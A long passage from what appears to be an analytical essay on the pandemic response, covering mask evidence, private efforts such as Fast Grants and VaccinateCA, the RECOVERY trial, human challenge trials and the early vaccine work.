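In July 2020 Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies aerosols, and Donald Milton, a professor of environmental health, published an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists. They admitted that the evidence for airborne transmission was incomplete, but argued that health agencies had accepted transmission by droplets and surfaces on evidence that was also incomplete. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding.

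Within days the WHO said it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. By the spring of 2021 its public advice said people could inhale the virus at close range and in badly ventilated indoor spaces, and by the end of that year it was using the word "airborne". In 2024 it published new terms agreed with other health agencies. Experts now speak of "infectious respiratory particles" of any size that travel "through the air", and no longer divide them at 5 micrometres.

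The WHO had an argument for being slow to call the virus airborne. In hospitals, that label requires respirators and special isolation rooms, as with measles, and most of the world had too few of either. The committee behind the June guidance openly considered the availability and cost of respirators when it recommended surgical masks for most hospital work. But opening a window needs no scarce equipment, and the WHO could have advised it prominently without settling whether the virus was airborne. As with cloth masks, a shortage of the best equipment delayed advice about measures that cost almost nothing.

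### What the mask trials found

Danish researchers ran the first randomized trial of masks against COVID-19, DANMASK-19, in April and May 2020. They assigned about 6,000 adults to receive either 50 surgical masks with advice to wear them outside the home, or no such advice. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the others had been infected. The confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a 46% reduction in the odds of infection to a 23% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections. It gives fair evidence against an effect that large, but can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn the masks exactly as instructed. The trial also couldn't measure source control (how well masks protect people other than the wearer), because it followed only the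 participants, and hardly anyone around them wore a mask.

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, and his colleagues tested the effect of many people wearing masks at once in a randomized trial of 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults. Free masks, reminders and encouragement from local leaders raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. The researchers took blood from people who reported symptoms and consented. Symptomatic infections confirmed by these blood tests were about 9% lower in the mask villages. The reduction was 11% in villages that received surgical masks, and 35% among people over 60 in those villages. The estimate for cloth masks was smaller and compatible with no effect. People in the mask villages also kept their distance slightly more often, which counts against the fear that masks create a false sense of security but may explain part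 of the benefit.

The result is fragile. The statisticians Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and found that the number of confirmed cases differed by only 20 between the two groups. Most of the difference in rates arose because the mask group contained more people. Field staff knew which villages were assigned masks, so they may have enrolled people differently in the two groups. The trial is the best direct evidence for masks in a community, and it suggests but does not prove that surgical masks have a modest benefit.

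In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a review of such trials for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Comparing medical masks with no masks, they estimated a 5% reduction in flu-like or COVID-like illness, with a confidence interval from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase. They found essentially no difference in laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19, with a confidence interval from 28% fewer cases to 42% more. Most of the trials were about flu, and in many of them people often left their masks off. Jefferson told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference, and newspaper columnists reported that masks did not work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in March that this was "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She wrote that the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and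 that the results were inconclusive.

She was right about the numbers, but a government needs to know whether promoting masks works, since it can only recommend or require them. A person who wants to know whether a well-fitted N95 will protect them on a train should give more weight to laboratory measurements of filters. These measurements also explain why cloth masks did poorly in Bangladesh. The fabrics in studies that the WHO reviewed stopped between 0.7% and 60% of particles.

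Even a modest effect would have mattered in March 2020, because it compounds. If masks had cut the number of people each patient infected by 10%, then after ten rounds of infection, or roughly seven weeks, there would have been about 35% as many new cases as without masks (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The epidemic would still have been growing quickly. Criticism of the advice is therefore partly justified, because officials discouraged a cheap measure that might have helped somewhat and had no grounds for saying that it would not. The evidence does not support the larger claim that early masks would have contained the virus.

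### The effect on trust

Tufekci had predicted that the early message would backfire, because people would notice they were being told that masks worked for doctors but not for them. At first Americans readily followed the new advice. The share who told Gallup they had recently worn a mask rose from 38% to 62% during April 2020.

Polls by KFF, a health research group, show that trust fell later. The share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about the virus dropped from 83% in April to 67% in September, and the share who trusted Fauci dropped from 78% to 68%. The polls don't show what caused the decline. In the same months, the president quarrelled with his own health officials, masks became a sign of party loyalty, and the CDC revised its advice on testing under political pressure. In a survey by Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues in early 2022, most people with little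 trust in the CDC gave political influence and conflicting recommendations as reasons. The mask reversal was the best-known example of conflicting recommendations, but the survey does not show how much of the distrust it caused.

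## Fast Grants and other private efforts to fill gaps

During the first year of the pandemic, private groups did several jobs that Americans expected public agencies to do. An economist and a technology executive raised money for grants that reached virologists within days. Journalists counted the country's tests, and later software engineers called pharmacies to find out which had vaccine. These efforts were quick and cheap, so they are evidence about whether agencies could have avoided their failures.

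### Grants in 48 hours

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States, with a budget of about $42 billion in 2020. That March, leading coronavirus researchers were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing NIH grants on the new virus. According to Fortune (2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, agreed to act in a five-minute phone call. They founded Fast Grants with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, and opened it to applications in April. *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020), posted on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, announced grants of $10,000 to $500,000 for scientists.

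The founders described the results in June 2021 in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, an essay published by a venture capital firm. They compared their process with the NIH's:

| | Fast Grants | Ordinary NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A form that takes under 30 minutes | A long proposal |
| Reviewers of a successful application | At least 3 | Typically 10 to 20 |
| Basis for approval | Strong support from one or two reviewers | Broad agreement |
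| Time to a decision | 48 hours at first, two weeks in later rounds | 200 to 600 days |

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read more than 6,000 applications and spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or four to eight minutes per application. They could work this fast partly because only scientists who ran their own laboratories and were already studying COVID-19 could apply, and partly because the founders were willing to make mistakes. The programme made the wait for funding much shorter, but it turned down nearly everyone. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reported that about 4,000 applications in the first round led to 127 awards worth some $21 million, and that the programme then paused. Over all of 2020, Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, so about 4% of applicants succeeded.

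Much of the money came from rich individuals, some of whom gave a million dollars or more without speaking to the founders. Few organisations contributed, and the founders suspect this is because foundation staff find it easier to defend a grant to an established institution than to an untried project. If they are right, foundation staff face the same lopsided blame that Yudkowsky sees among regulators, but the founders are guessing at other people's motives.

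### What the grants achieved

In the founders' survey of grant recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the money, and 32% said it had sped the work up by "a few months". On science funding in general, 57% said they spent over a quarter of their time applying for grants, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.

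These numbers are weak evidence of what Fast Grants achieved. The founders surveyed only grant recipients, who were telling a funder how much its money had mattered, and the founders did not publish how many replied. The thousands of rejected applicants, especially those who narrowly missed out, would have been a natural comparison group. Following up on their projects would have shown how often scientists found the money elsewhere. The founders admit that most recipients might have found other funding eventually. They estimate that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner, and they say that Fast Grants did not change the vaccine timeline.

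The complaint that federal funding was slow has better support. Berkeley's press office wrote in May 2020 that the university's researchers had sent the NIH many proposals since the pandemic began and that the agency had funded none.

The best-known project that Fast Grants supported is SalivaDirect, a PCR test from Yale. Patients spit into a tube, so clinics do not need scarce nasal swabs or trained staff to take samples. The team also removed a step that required scarce chemicals and gave the method to other laboratories instead of selling kits. The FDA authorized the test on 15 August 2020, about four months after Fast Grants opened. According to the founders of Fast Grants, the Yale School of Public Health could not fund the work in time. The National Basketball Association and its players' union also paid for the research because they wanted to test players. The FDA had already authorized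 a saliva test from Rutgers University in April, so saliva tests would have existed without Fast Grants, though perhaps not such a cheap one so soon.

Another project looked more promising in 2021 than it does now. The founders reported that early analysis of one trial suggested a common generic drug might cut hospitalization by about 40%. They did not name the drug, but the description fits fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that the TOGETHER trial tested in Brazil with Fast Grants money. In the published results, 11% of patients on fluvoxamine went to hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, compared with 16% on the placebo. The FDA declined to authorize the drug for COVID-19 in May 2022, and later American trials found no clear benefit.

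Fast Grants also paid for drug trials in the United States, but the founders were disappointed that very few took place. University ethics boards and other administrators were slow to approve the trials, and faster funding did not speed up approval.

### The RECOVERY trial and RADx

Britain's government and universities handled drug trials much better. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University designed the publicly funded RECOVERY trial and enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. Doctors in 176 National Health Service hospitals could enter patients with a short online form. A computer then randomly assigned each patient to ordinary care, either alone or with one of several existing drugs. The researchers mostly needed to know who was alive after 28 days, which they could learn from routine health records. They could also drop one drug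 and add another without starting a new trial.

On 16 June the team announced that dexamethasone, a steroid costing a few pounds per patient, reduced deaths. The team had compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who did not.

| Patients at the time of random assignment | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
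| On oxygen, without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

On these figures, giving dexamethasone to eight ventilated patients prevented about one death. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed, which doctors could not have learned by treating everyone and watching who recovered. British hospitals began using the drug for patients on oxygen the same day. Earlier that month the trial had found that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals around the world were already giving, did not reduce deaths.

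RECOVERY succeeded because it was large and simple, and a single national health service made both easier. American researchers had plenty of patients but spread them across many small studies. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA later reviewed registered trials of COVID-19 treatments and found that only about 5% of the treatment groups were in trials that were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer. Private donors could not have fixed this by funding individual laboratories.

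The NIH could also move quickly. It started a randomized trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir on 21 February, before RECOVERY existed. On 29 April, five days after Congress provided the money, it launched Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), a $1.5 billion programme to develop new tests. In the programme's main branch, experts spent about a week examining each promising proposal, and companies that passed received money in stages as they met their targets. The first large awards, $249 million to seven companies, came on 31 July. RADx also backed Ellume, which made the first non-prescription home test. Funding products this quickly carries a risk of failure, and Ellume later recalled about two million of those tests because of false positives.

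RADx is better evidence than Fast Grants that the NIH could have acted sooner in 2020, because the NIH ran RADx itself, under the same laws as its other programs. RADx was fast because it had new money and a process built for the emergency, but the NIH had neither until three months after the first American case.

### The COVID Tracking Project

Federal officials also lacked basic information. According to Route Fifty's *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021), the CDC had never collected complete national testing figures for any infectious disease. In early March 2020, when officials were talking about millions of tests, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, two journalists at The Atlantic, called every state and found that laboratories had tested fewer than 2,000 people. Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist, had been tracking similar data in a spreadsheet.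 The three of them and the editor Erin Kissane founded the COVID Tracking Project, which they expected to run for a week or two.

The COVID Tracking Project published figures every day for a year. BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void* describes an afternoon shift in late 2020 when volunteers copied close to 800 numbers from the websites of 56 states and territories, and others checked each one. Hawaii's hospital figures usually appeared first on the lieutenant governor's social media accounts. By then the project had 300 active volunteers, 30 paid staff and $1.42 million in donations. It also graded each state on the quality of its data. At first 10 states and territories earned an A or better, and by November 40 did, although some would probably have improved anyway.

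The government came to depend on this work. The White House reproduced one of the project's charts in April 2020, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *CDC and HHS Failed to Track COVID-19 Data*. In late spring the CDC set up its own team of more than a dozen people to copy figures from state websites, which the volunteers had been doing since March. A CDC director told BloombergQuint that the agency was short of resources and had trouble recruiting technical staff. That is a fair explanation for why its automated reporting system took just over a year to include every state, but not for why the CDC started copying so late, since copying took only a few people and a spreadsheet.

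The project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021 because its founders judged that federal data had become good enough. Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* quotes Madrigal's two reasons for the improvement. He thought the Trump administration had been suppressing some of the information, and that the federal systems had taken time to build.

### VaccinateCA

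By mid-January 2021, California had reported using only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received, though reporting delays may partly explain the low figure. Eligible people could not find out where to get vaccinated. Iowa Public Radio (2021) broadcast the story of a Californian who asked his doctor and pharmacist and then searched the state's website, without success.

On 14 January Patrick McKenzie, an American technology worker living in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that someone build a website listing available vaccine doses. Volunteers organised by Karl Yang began that night. They called pharmacies, asked whether a 65-year-old could get a vaccine, and published the answers. On the first day they made 125 calls and found 24 places with doses. The effort became a charity, VaccinateCA, with McKenzie as chief executive. He told its history in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress,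 2022).

VaccinateCA's phone calls sometimes solved problems directly. None of the 13 Rite Aid pharmacies in San Bernardino County had received any appointments, because the county's booking site did not list them. A caller noticed, the pharmacist rang the county, and the pharmacies were on the site within half an hour. VaccinateCA estimates that this released more than 500 doses. Its larger contribution was probably the data it supplied to Google, which began using it on 2 March. Google had reliable information on 127 vaccination sites in California before that and about 5,000 afterwards. By late May the group was tracking more than 75,000 locations nationwide.

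The federal government launched its own site, Vaccines.gov, on 4 May. McKenzie says it left out about half of the country's doses. Some pharmacy chains had agreed to take part only if the government did not publish their stock, and the site did not show doses that states and counties controlled. VaccinateCA had signed no such agreements, so it could publish whatever pharmacists told its callers.

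In *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, an episode of his podcast Complex Systems, McKenzie said that the effort probably saved a few thousand lives. He assumes that vaccinating 10,000 people one day sooner saves one life. On that assumption, the effort would have saved 3,000 lives if, for example, it got ten million people their doses three days earlier. His estimate also depends on what would otherwise have happened to those doses. While vaccine was scarce, a dose that one person found through the website was often one that somebody else did not get, so the information saved time only when the dose would otherwise have stayed in a freezer.

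Publishing every location on a public map also had a drawback, because it helped people with a car and free time find doses that California had reserved for residents of poorer neighbourhoods. McKenzie answers that the residency checks mostly kept out the people they were meant to help, who were the least likely to have the right papers.

VaccinateCA spent about $1.2 million in all. It planned to operate until the end of August 2021, but several funders decided in June that the supply problem was over and withdrew promised grants. The charity let its staff go at the end of that month and began sending visitors to Vaccines.gov in early August.

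### Do the volunteers count as part of an adequate society?

A few hundred volunteers did this work, so the agencies presumably could have done it too. That is hard to dispute for the testing figures, since the CDC eventually copied the volunteers' method. The argument is weaker for research funding. Fast Grants gave away a sum equal to about 0.1% of the NIH's annual budget and answered only to its donors, while an agency that spends public money has good reasons to document its choices and treat applicants evenly. But in RADx, the NIH shortened its process and still reviewed proposals carefully.

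A defender of the American response could reply that volunteers and donors are part of American society, and that a response can be adequate without the government doing everything itself. Other countries might not have allowed these projects. When funders asked VaccinateCA to expand to one country, contacts there warned that a local team would be arrested and beaten if it embarrassed the government. In the United States, the IRS gave the group charitable status in just over three weeks instead of the usual three to six months.

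Yudkowsky's yardstick is the price per life saved. If VaccinateCA saved 3,000 lives, it spent about $400 on each. If McKenzie's estimate is ten times too high, the price was still only about $4,000, while American regulators commonly treat spending around $10 million to prevent one death as worthwhile. Yet a month after vaccinations began, nobody had taken this opportunity. VaccinateCA started because one man wrote a tweet and the right people happened to read it, and its money ran out before he thought the work was finished. Private initiative made the United States more adequate than its agencies were, but it was too haphazard to make up for their failures. Nobody knows how many similar gaps went unfilled, because there is no record of the efforts that never started.

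Private groups did best when a project lacked money or information, but they could do little when it needed official permission. The Seattle Flu Study had a working test but received orders to stop, and the campaign group 1Day Sooner could recruit volunteers for a human challenge trial but could not begin one. Charities also had no power to license a vaccine or require hospitals to report cases.

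### Successors

Fast Grants raised nearly $7 million more in late 2021 and quickly sent almost $4 million of it to researchers working on vaccines against all coronaviruses, according to George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021). By January 2022, Fast Grants had stopped taking applications because it lacked funds.

Other funders have borrowed parts of the model. Asparouhova (2023) profiled new science funders, including Impetus Grants, which promised funding decisions on ageing research within weeks. Collison and Hsu later founded the Arc Institute with the biochemist Silvana Konermann. It gives its scientists eight years of funding to spend as they choose, and was still growing in 2025. Manifund, an online funding platform whose staff cite Fast Grants as an influence, lets individual grantmakers approve projects quickly. Governments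 have also experimented with how they fund research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which started work in 2023, gives programme directors wide freedom over what to fund. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a plan to support independent research teams with large multi-year budgets.

Most of these successors aim to give scientists more freedom in ordinary times. None was designed to pay virologists in the first week of an outbreak, and Fast Grants had to find donors after the virus arrived.

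## The human challenge trials that were proposed in 2020

Human challenge trials needed official approval more than money. CenterWatch reported that by July 2020, more than 32,000 people in 140 countries had told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they would let doctors infect them with the coronavirus to speed up vaccine testing. No government ran such a trial that year. Researchers in Britain infected their first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the country began vaccinating the public. Supporters had argued that challenge trials could save thousands of lives or more, but that depends on how much sooner people would have been vaccinated.

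### Why a challenge trial needs so few people

A phase 3 trial has to be large because most of its volunteers never meet the virus while it lasts. The number of cases that researchers can expect in the placebo group is

expected cases = number of people × share who catch the disease during the trial

If 1% of the placebo group in an ordinary vaccine trial catch the virus, researchers need 2,600 people in that group to get 26 cases. In a challenge trial, researchers control the share infected by giving everyone a measured dose of the virus. The dose in the British trial infected 53% of the volunteers, so a placebo group of 50 would produce about 26 cases. A vaccine with 90% efficacy would leave about three cases in a vaccinated group of the same size. Researchers would see that difference within weeks, and it would be too large to be due to chance.

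Scientists have infected volunteers with influenza in challenge trials since the 1930s, and in 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine for travellers largely on the results of such a trial.

### The proposal of March 2020

The idea reached a wide audience on 31 March 2020, when *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed replacing phase 3 trials with challenge trials. The paper was by Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith. Forecasts at the time put a vaccine at least 12 to 18 months away.

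One 2020 proposal would have recruited healthy people aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading fast. Doctors would give small groups increasing doses of the virus until they found one that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then randomly assign about 100 new volunteers to a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, expose everyone to the virus, and compare how much virus each group carried or how soon symptoms appeared. Volunteers would stay in isolation and have priority for intensive care.

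If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly and the ill, would receive it in an ordinary trial to check its short-term safety. This trial would be less able to rule out rare side effects than a phase 3 trial. When a side effect appears in none of *n* people, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 people, and about 1 in 7,000 for the 20,000 or so who get the vaccine in a large phase 3 trial.

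The plan had one safety advantage. Some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made the disease worse in animals. Doctors could discover such an effect after harming a handful of people if they infected vaccinated volunteers a few at a time, whereas a phase 3 trial might expose thousands to the risk before anyone noticed.

### The campaign and the official responses

Josh Morrison, who had founded a group for kidney donors, started 1Day Sooner with Sophie Rose, according to *Open letter supporting human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). On 15 July the group published a letter to Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, signed by 125 experts, including 15 Nobel laureates, and about 2,000 volunteers. Proffitt (2020) reported in *2000 Volunteers Urge NIH to Begin Human Challenge Trials For COVID-19* that they asked governments for "immediate preparations", including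 safe production of the virus and secure places to house volunteers, which was a smaller request than permission to start infecting people.

Collins had said he was open to discussing challenge trials but that the NIH was not ready to plan one. Earlier in July, members of an NIH working group on vaccines had written in the New England Journal of Medicine that it would be unethical to infect healthy people without a life-saving treatment available, and that ordinary randomized trials were the most efficient route to a vaccine. Anthony Fauci told National Geographic that the NIH was still preparing a strain in case a challenge trial became necessary.

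The WHO had already published eight criteria on 6 May for judging whether a COVID-19 challenge study was ethical. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, 2021) later set them out in a journal. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted that the WHO had neither endorsed nor rejected such trials, and that experts disagreed sharply about whether the trials required an effective treatment.

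Some critics doubted the benefit more than the ethics. In *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2020) argued that the possibility of a faster vaccine was not enough to justify the risk, and that supporters had to show people would actually receive it sooner. Two days after the open letter, the health advocacy group AVAC complained in its *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development* (2020) that the letter spent only three short paragraphs on how challenge studies would save time. AVAC also accused a group at Oxford University of taking advantage of weak British regulation.

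### The British trial

British researchers announced plans for a challenge trial in October 2020. The government put £33.6 million into the project, and Imperial College London ran it with the company hVIVO and the Royal Free Hospital. On 17 February 2021, an ethics committee approved infecting volunteers, the same week that the country reached its target of offering 15 million people a first vaccine dose.

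AVAC's complaint about regulation was partly right. The British medicines regulator decided that the study did not need its authorization, because the study tested no medicine and so was not a clinical trial. But the government had assembled an ethics committee to review the study, and the committee trained for two days and used the WHO's criteria as a template, according to the Health Research Authority's *Reviewing the world's first COVID-19 challenge study* (2021). Testing a vaccine would have required the regulator's authorization and a new ethics review.

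From 6 March to early July 2021, doctors put drops of virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 30. The dose was the smallest that laboratories could measure, about as much as a single droplet of nasal fluid contains at the peak of infection. Volunteers spent at least 17 days in quarantine and could earn up to £4,565. Ben Killingley and his colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2022, and O'Hare (2022), in *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection*, summarised them for Imperial:

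| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Became infected | 18 of the 34 volunteers analysed |
| Had mild to moderate symptoms | 16 of the 18 |
| Became seriously ill | None |
| Lost their sense of smell | 13, of whom 3 had not fully recovered after 90 days |
| Average time from exposure to first symptoms and detectable virus | 42 hours |
| Peak amount of virus | About day 5 |
| Infectious virus last found | Day 9 on average, day 12 at the latest |

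The researchers left two volunteers out of the analysis because they had developed antibodies before receiving the virus. They also gave six volunteers the antiviral remdesivir as a precaution.

*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of computerised tests of memory and reasoning that the volunteers took before and after the infection. The infected group scored slightly lower than the uninfected group at every stage for a year. None of the volunteers reported lasting problems, and a comparison of 18 people with 16 can easily mislead, but nobody could have described this sort of lasting effect to volunteers in 2020.

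Because the trial never reached the stage of trying a vaccine, its most useful results were about testing for infection. Rapid antigen tests reliably detected infectious virus, except at the very start and end of an infection. The researchers calculated that testing twice a week would catch an infection before the person had produced 70 to 80% of their infectious virus. American regulators had argued about such tests through most of 2020 with much poorer evidence. A similar study that summer could have helped settle the argument, even without a vaccine to test.

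### How many lives could an earlier trial have saved?

The supporters' main claim was about vaccines. Eyal and colleagues wrote that the lives saved could number "in the thousands or conceivably millions". The reasoning behind such estimates is

deaths averted = months gained × deaths that vaccination would avert in each month

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial later estimated that vaccines prevented between 14.4 and 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of 1.2 to 1.65 million a month. If a challenge trial had brought the whole global vaccination campaign forward by a month, it would have been one of the most valuable experiments in history.

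Vaccination can start only once there is proof that the vaccine works, enough safety data, and a supply of doses. Faster proof of efficacy therefore allows an earlier start only if that proof would otherwise arrive last. If manufacturing takes longest, for example, the start date stays the same.

If a government had started work on 1 April 2020, the day after the proposal appeared, an optimistic schedule would have had the trial finished on 1 November, eight days before Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked. This schedule allows three months to grow a clean batch of virus and get approval, although the British team needed four months just to get from its October briefing to ethical approval. It allows two months to find the right dose, half what the British took, and two more to vaccinate volunteers, infect them and watch the results.

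A team that already had the virus and the dose ready would have had results sooner. The leading companies were not ready to begin their final trials until 27 July, so a two-month challenge trial starting then would have ended in late September, about six weeks before the real announcement. Even that gain would have required regulators to accept less safety data. In October 2020 the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, and Pfizer met that condition only in mid-November.

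Suppose regulators had relented and vaccination had really started six weeks earlier. When the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, American officials had about 6.4 million doses, enough for 3.2 million people. If, as Patrick McKenzie assumes, vaccinating 10,000 people one day sooner saves one life, vaccinating all 3.2 million 42 days earlier would have saved about 13,000 lives. This estimate is probably too high in one respect, because factories had not yet made many of those doses in late October, and too low in another, because nursing-home residents were among the first in line and their risk of death was far above average. That is still many lives, but only about a hundredth of the estimate based on the global monthly average.

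In *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) simulated ordinary trials, challenge trials and adaptive trials, in which researchers adjust the design as results come in. They ran the simulations under 756 combinations of assumptions to see which design would avert the most deaths in each. The value of a challenge trial has to be worked out scenario by scenario because it depends on the epidemic and on how quickly the other designs deliver an answer.

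In the spring of 2020 nobody knew that phase 3 trials would take only three and a half months. They finished quickly partly because infections surged that autumn. Earlier in the year, scientists had worried that lockdowns would suppress the virus so well that too few volunteers would catch it, as *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* describes. A challenge trial was insurance against that. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of saving 13,000 lives, the £33.6 million Britain spent works out at about £26,000 per expected life saved, far less than governments are normally willing to pay.

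The open letter's actual request holds up well when judged by what was known at the time. Preparing the virus and the facilities in April 2020 was a known, feasible and inexpensive step, and governments that put it off made a mistake. Whether to skip phase 3 altogether was much less clear, so the refusal to skip it is weak evidence that the response was inadequate.

### The objections

The NIH working group objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for COVID-19. Researchers who infect volunteers with typhoid can cure them with antibiotics. From June 2020 doctors could give COVID-19 patients dexamethasone, but it saved only a minority of those who would otherwise have died. The best reply is that a cure matters only because it lowers the risk, and the risk to young, healthy people was already low. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial estimated that the disease killed about 3 in 10,000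 infected people in their twenties. That is close to the risk of dying after donating a kidney, which society lets people do for strangers. Among 100 infected volunteers of that age, the chance of even one death would have been about 3%, and lower after doctors had screened out anyone with a health problem.

Eyal and colleagues also argued that volunteers from badly affected areas would probably catch the virus anyway, so the trial would add little risk. The argument was reasonable in March 2020 but became weaker as vaccines approached, because someone who avoided infection for a few more months could then be vaccinated.

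Another objection was that the volunteers would be young, while most of the people who needed the vaccine were old. Eyal and colleagues proposed comparing the two groups' immune responses in the larger safety study. The comparison would help only if scientists knew which immune response protects people, and in 2020 they did not. A challenge trial in young adults would also measure protection against mild infection, while governments mainly wanted to prevent severe disease. This is a stronger objection than the lack of a cure because more care for the volunteers would not remove it.

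Critics questioned whether anyone could consent to risks that nobody understood. Supporters answered that people consent to uncertain danger when they join a fire brigade or take the first dose of an experimental drug, and that researchers could test whether volunteers understood what was and wasn't known. The reply is convincing for competent adults who are told plainly that long-term effects are unknown. It shows that these volunteers were entitled to weigh the risks, but not that the risks were acceptable.

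The effect on public trust is the hardest to judge. One death in a challenge trial might have turned people against unrelated vaccines, and a small fall in uptake could have cancelled the gain from a faster result. There is little direct evidence. The British trial caused no serious injuries, so it did not show how the public would react to one. *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (Kestelyn, September 2026), a survey of 242 students at a medical university in Vietnam, found cautious support for challenge studies, though less than for ordinary trials. Students were more willing to take part if rescue treatment and long-term compensation for harm were available and they trusted the institutions involved.

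### Keeping the capacity ready

Being able to run a challenge trial at short notice could be useful in the next pandemic, whether or not one would have produced results before Pfizer's phase 3 trial. The next pandemic may spread in a way that makes phase 3 trials slow, or the first vaccines may fail. Governments can keep an isolation unit, trained staff and an agreed review process ready, though no one can prepare a strain of the virus until it is identified.

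Singapore's experience shows what was missing in 2020. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to run challenge studies there stalled because the country lacked suitable quarantine rooms, experience and settled rules. Singapore has since built a high-level isolation unit and begun infecting volunteers with the delta variant of the coronavirus, following the British protocol. The researchers also plan a register of volunteers and a store of viruses.

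Other countries are building similar capacity. MUSICC, an international project led from Imperial with money from the European Union and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is using challenge studies to develop vaccines that block coronavirus infection itself. It began recruiting for its second study in August 2026. Interna Therapeutics (2026) announced in March that Oxford would test its preventive nasal spray on volunteers exposed to the coronavirus. Chin (2026) reported in *A Canadian first* that Canadian researchers began their country's first influenza challenge study in September, partly to prepare for future pandemics.

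The WHO has written new criteria for challenge studies in any health emergency because it thinks scientists will probably propose them again. Regulators are still cautious. At a dengue symposium in Singapore in June 2025, officials from the European and Australian medicines agencies said they were open to seeing challenge results alongside field trials in an application to license a dengue vaccine. They would not yet accept challenge results in place of field trials, because small studies with weakened viruses cannot show how a vaccine performs across a whole population or reveal rare side effects.

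## Operation Warp Speed and the making of the vaccines

Ordinary phase 3 trials, which critics of challenge trials had preferred, produced efficacy results on 9 November 2020, ten months after scientists published the genome of the virus. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Operation Warp Speed, an American programme that committed at least $20 billion to vaccines, usually gets much of the credit. The programme is the best example for anyone who thinks rich societies handled the pandemic well.

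### Decades of earlier research

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one viral protein, wrapped in a tiny ball of fat. Cells take in the instructions and make the protein, and the immune system learns to attack it. The obvious target for COVID-19 was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. A laboratory could write the instructions from the genome, without growing the virus. Moderna and scientists at the NIH settled on their design on 13 January 2020, two days after the genome was published.

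They could move that quickly because other people had already solved the hard problems. The body treats foreign mRNA as a sign of infection and attacks it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that changing one of the mRNA's chemical building blocks prevents much of this reaction. Others learned to deliver RNA in fat particles, and in 2018 the FDA approved the first drug that used them.

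Vaccine designers also had to keep the spike protein from changing shape, as it does when it enters a cell, because the most useful antibodies recognise its earlier shape. After MERS appeared in 2012, Barney Graham of the NIH, Jason McLellan and their colleagues found that two small changes hold the protein in that shape. They published the method in 2017, and Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Janssen and Novavax all used it. In July 2020, the NIH combined its existing networks of HIV trial clinics to recruit volunteers for COVID-19 vaccine trials.

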